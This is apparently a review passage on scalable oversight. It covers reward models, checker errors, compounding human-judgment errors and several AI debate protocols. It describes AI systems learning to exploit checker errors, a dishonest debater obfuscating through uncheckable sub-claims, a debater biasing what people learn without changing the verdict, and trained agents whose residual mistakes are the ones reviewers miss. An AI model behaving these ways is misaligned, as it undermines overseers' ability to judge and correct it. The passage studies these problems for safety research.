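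A model can be accurate on past data and still overestimate the benefit of the option it rates highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate and well calibrated, and researchers test it on separate data. The model predicts a large benefit from its highest-rated option, which lies where there is little data, but the actual benefit is zero.

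Research on training with automatic checkers supports the distinction between random and lasting errors. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, random errors mostly delay learning, though with a fixed training budget they can also lower the final result. Training may stall or collapse when a lasting error leads the checker to accept wrong outputs that the AI system can learn to produce. Lasting errors that the system can't trigger do less damage.

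*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested how lasting errors affect training, using checkers that always misjudged outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, stalled or collapsed, so a checker's overall error rate isn't enough to predict the outcome. In predictive oversight, the predictor copies the mistakes that overseers share, and an AI system can learn to exploit mistakes of this kind.

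### Does a more accurate reward model train a better system?

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train an AI system arbitrarily slowly. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the system is likely to produce, training changes the system slowly, even when the ranking is perfect.

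They tested this with a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and let an existing reward model stand in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on different data and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. They put all six on the same overall scale, then measured how much the language model's true reward rose after one pass through the training questions:

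| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Spread of scores on the system's own answers | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the system's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Spread and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the system starts to exploit the reward model's errors and the true reward can level off or fall. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, since only the order of the scores matters.

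Inconsistent labels might also reduce the spread of a reward model's scores, since the model learns smaller gaps between answers. Rescaling the scores would undo this if every gap shrank by the same proportion. But people label some kinds of answer less consistently than others, and a reward model trained on their labels would score those answers closer together. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, since their labels came from a model.

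Other studies also find that accuracy is a weak guide to training results:

- *RewardBench 2* (2025) found reward models that did well on its benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but poorly in PPO, a common training method. They were a poor match for the system being trained or for the questions used in training.
- *R-Align* (2026) studied AI judges that explain their verdicts. On one benchmark, their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the systems they trained. A score that also took their reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95.
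- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weighted each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

In the *R-Align* comparison, all the judges' accuracies fell between 73% and 76%. Such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely. Noise in the human labels may be part of the reason the range is narrow, because label errors shrink the measured gaps between predictors. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark based on individual users' preferences predicts training results better than other benchmarks.

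### Long chains of judgments

Errors can also accumulate when one conclusion depends on many human answers. Suppose it depends on a hundred answers, each 98% likely to be right, and a single mistake is enough to spoil it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred answers are right is only 13% (0.98^100). Raising that chance to 90% would require each answer to be 99.9% reliable. Taking the majority of three independent answers to each question would raise it to 89%.

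The result depends on how the errors are related and how the conclusion uses the answers. If the errors always occurred together, all hundred answers would be right 98% of the time. If the conclusion only required most answers to be "yes", and about two thirds of the correct answers were "yes", a few independent mistakes would almost never change the conclusion.

### Debate with a person whose answers vary

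AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way of settling large questions with few human judgments. Two AI models argue about an answer until their disagreement is narrow enough for a person to settle.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version of debate for people who don't always give the same answer. They model human judgment as a random oracle, which answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. The overseer who approves a deletion with probability 0.7 fits this model. The two AI models predict human answers as they debate, and during training real people answer only a question that the models dispute. After training, nobody is asked, and users trust the first model's output unless the second objects, which makes this a form of predictive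 oversight.

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and writes instructions for reviewing the studies. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which takes human judgment. Model A claims that following the instructions would give the answer "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and model B disputes this. The debate has four rules:

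1. At each step, A states the probability of a "yes", given the earlier results. For a human judgment, this is a prediction, such as a 75% chance that a person would call a particular study flawed.
2. A and B jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1 that neither can control. If it is no higher than A's probability, the result of the step is "yes".
3. B can stop the debate at any step by claiming that A's probability is wrong. People then answer that one question many times. A wins if their share of yes answers is close enough to A's figure, and otherwise B wins.
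4. If B never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

How accurate A's reported probabilities need to be depends on how much small errors can add up. Suppose there are 1,000 judgments, people would always say yes to each, and the final answer is "yes" only if every judgment is. The correct probability of a final "yes" is then 100%. If A reports 99.9% at every step, each figure is off by only 1/1,000, but the final answer is "yes" 37% of the time. Over T steps, errors of 1/T can add up to a large change in the result. Errors this small are also hard to detect, since telling 50% from 50.1% takes about a million answers.

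Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the instructions to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if people's probability of saying yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than K × δ. When all 1,000 answers must be "yes", K is about 1,000. If a majority is enough, and people say yes to each question 75% of the time, K is less than 4, because that 75% would have to fall by about 25 percentage points to overturn the result.

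The theorem covers instructions that would lead to "yes" either more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. In the first case, an honest A wins at least 60% of the time, whatever B does. In the second, an honest B holds A's chance of winning to 40% or less, even if A has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The number of human answers needed grows with K² and doesn't depend on the number of steps. If people always answered the same question the same way, a small fixed number of answers would be enough.

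Inconsistency greatly increases the number of human answers needed at the settings in the paper. With K = 1, A's probability must be accurate to within about 1/600, and the protocol requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The constants are loose, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, but even estimating a proportion near one half to within 1/600 takes about 350,000 answers. Nobody could run this version with people, though the theorem is useful for showing how the number of answers needed grows.

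Nobody could give thousands of independent answers to one question, so the answers would have to come from a large pool of people. The debate would then determine what the pool tends to say, which may differ from what any particular overseer would say. The theorem also treats the probabilities of human answers as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

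### Arguments that small errors can't overturn

In the 2023 protocol, A has to write out every step, which may be impractical for a very long argument. A recursive debate is shorter. One model splits a claim into parts, the debate moves to one of them, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

A dishonest model can abuse this by splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the dishonest model can argue that it is by claiming that it has no factors in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, which is infeasible.

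Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second model an easier job. The first model, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the second, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each part. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of 100 parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1% chance of being false. That estimate is only one percentage point off for 99 of the parts, so the prover gains very little by picking one.

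A true claim can win only if its argument is ρ-stable. This means that if each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, even if the errors are correlated. One example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning it would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If each study had a 2% chance of being misjudged, the conclusion would be wrong at most 8% of the time. An argument that needs all 100 of its parts to be true has a ρ of 100, so a 2% chance of error in each part could be enough to overturn it every time.

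An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable. But if the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, because it can't distinguish a fragile true argument from a fragile false one. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) turns the same condition into a simpler protocol. The first model splits a claim into parts and states an answer for each. The second model checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and the first model loses at once if the sensitivity is above a threshold ρ. Otherwise the second model picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter most, and the debate continues on that part. A claim that 50 of 99 papers support a theory fails the check, because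 a single mistake would reverse the majority.

If the original claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to a false part. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false statement that a person can catch. About 190 debates are then enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time, whereas fully checking an argument with 99 parts at each level would involve about 970,000 statements. This guarantee holds for every question, while the 2025 one holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that relies only on people's answers, without information about how they reach them, can greatly reduce the amount of checking needed.

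However, both recursive protocols assume that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose 2% of answers are random slips. Over 190 debates about a true claim, the chance of at least one slip is 98%, so a rule that rejects a claim after one lost debate would reject nearly every true claim. Taking the majority of five independent answers at the end of each debate would cut the risk of rejecting a true claim to about 1.5%, but would require 950 answers. Taking a majority works only for questions that people usually get right.

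Because human answers in the 2023 protocol are random, the protocol has to tolerate small deviations in A's probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that A can use this freedom to influence what people learn from the debate without changing the verdict. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for example, A could choose accurate evidence that also suggests who is to blame for the damage. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose checking whether A's deviations lean the same way over many steps, which takes more human answers.

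| Protocol | Human answers | Required stability | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Random, independent | K-Lipschitz | Grows with K² |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed | ρ-stable, for true claims to win | One per debate, over about ρ^d debates in training |
| Holland and colleagues | Random, independent | K-Lipschitz | More than in 2023, for the extra check |
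| Li and colleagues | Fixed | Sensitivity of at most ρ in every round | One per debate, over about ρ^d debates |

Here d is the number of rounds.

Experiments on debate have mostly used AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's macro F1 score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the model that wrote the answer. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate made no difference. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement. All the problems had known answers, so the experiments don't show how well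 debate would work where human judges are inconsistent.

### When the pieces are still matters of judgment

Debate is supposed to end with a question that a person can answer reliably. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often won't be possible when AI agents do safety research. For example, someone deciding whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims has to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Splitting the larger question into smaller ones doesn't remove the need for that judgment, and experts may disagree about it.

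Errors in such judgments are also likely to be correlated. Reviewers share biases, studies share methods, and copies of one AI model share their training. Suppose ten studies all report that a system is safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong assumption would make them all miss the problem, the chance is at least 5%. Correlated errors made the chain of a hundred sub-answers safer because every answer had to be right, but they are dangerous here because only one study has to find the problem, and correlation makes it more likely that they all miss it.

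Training can make these errors harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if AI agents are trained to produce what reviewers approve, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones the reviewers miss. In this case of the optimizer's curse, the reviewers' errors persist, so asking the same reviewers again would not reveal the mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues still think that splitting up a question helps, as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. That condition may not be enough. Suppose reviewers judge a whole question correctly 70% of the time and each piece 98% of the time, with independent errors. If the conclusion depends on every piece being judged correctly, splitting the question into ten pieces raises accuracy to 82%, but splitting it into twenty lowers it to 67%. Accuracy would be higher if the argument still held with a few pieces judged wrongly.

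It isn't known whether the pieces of real safety questions are easier to judge than the whole questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, to see whether splitting the tasks up brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'.
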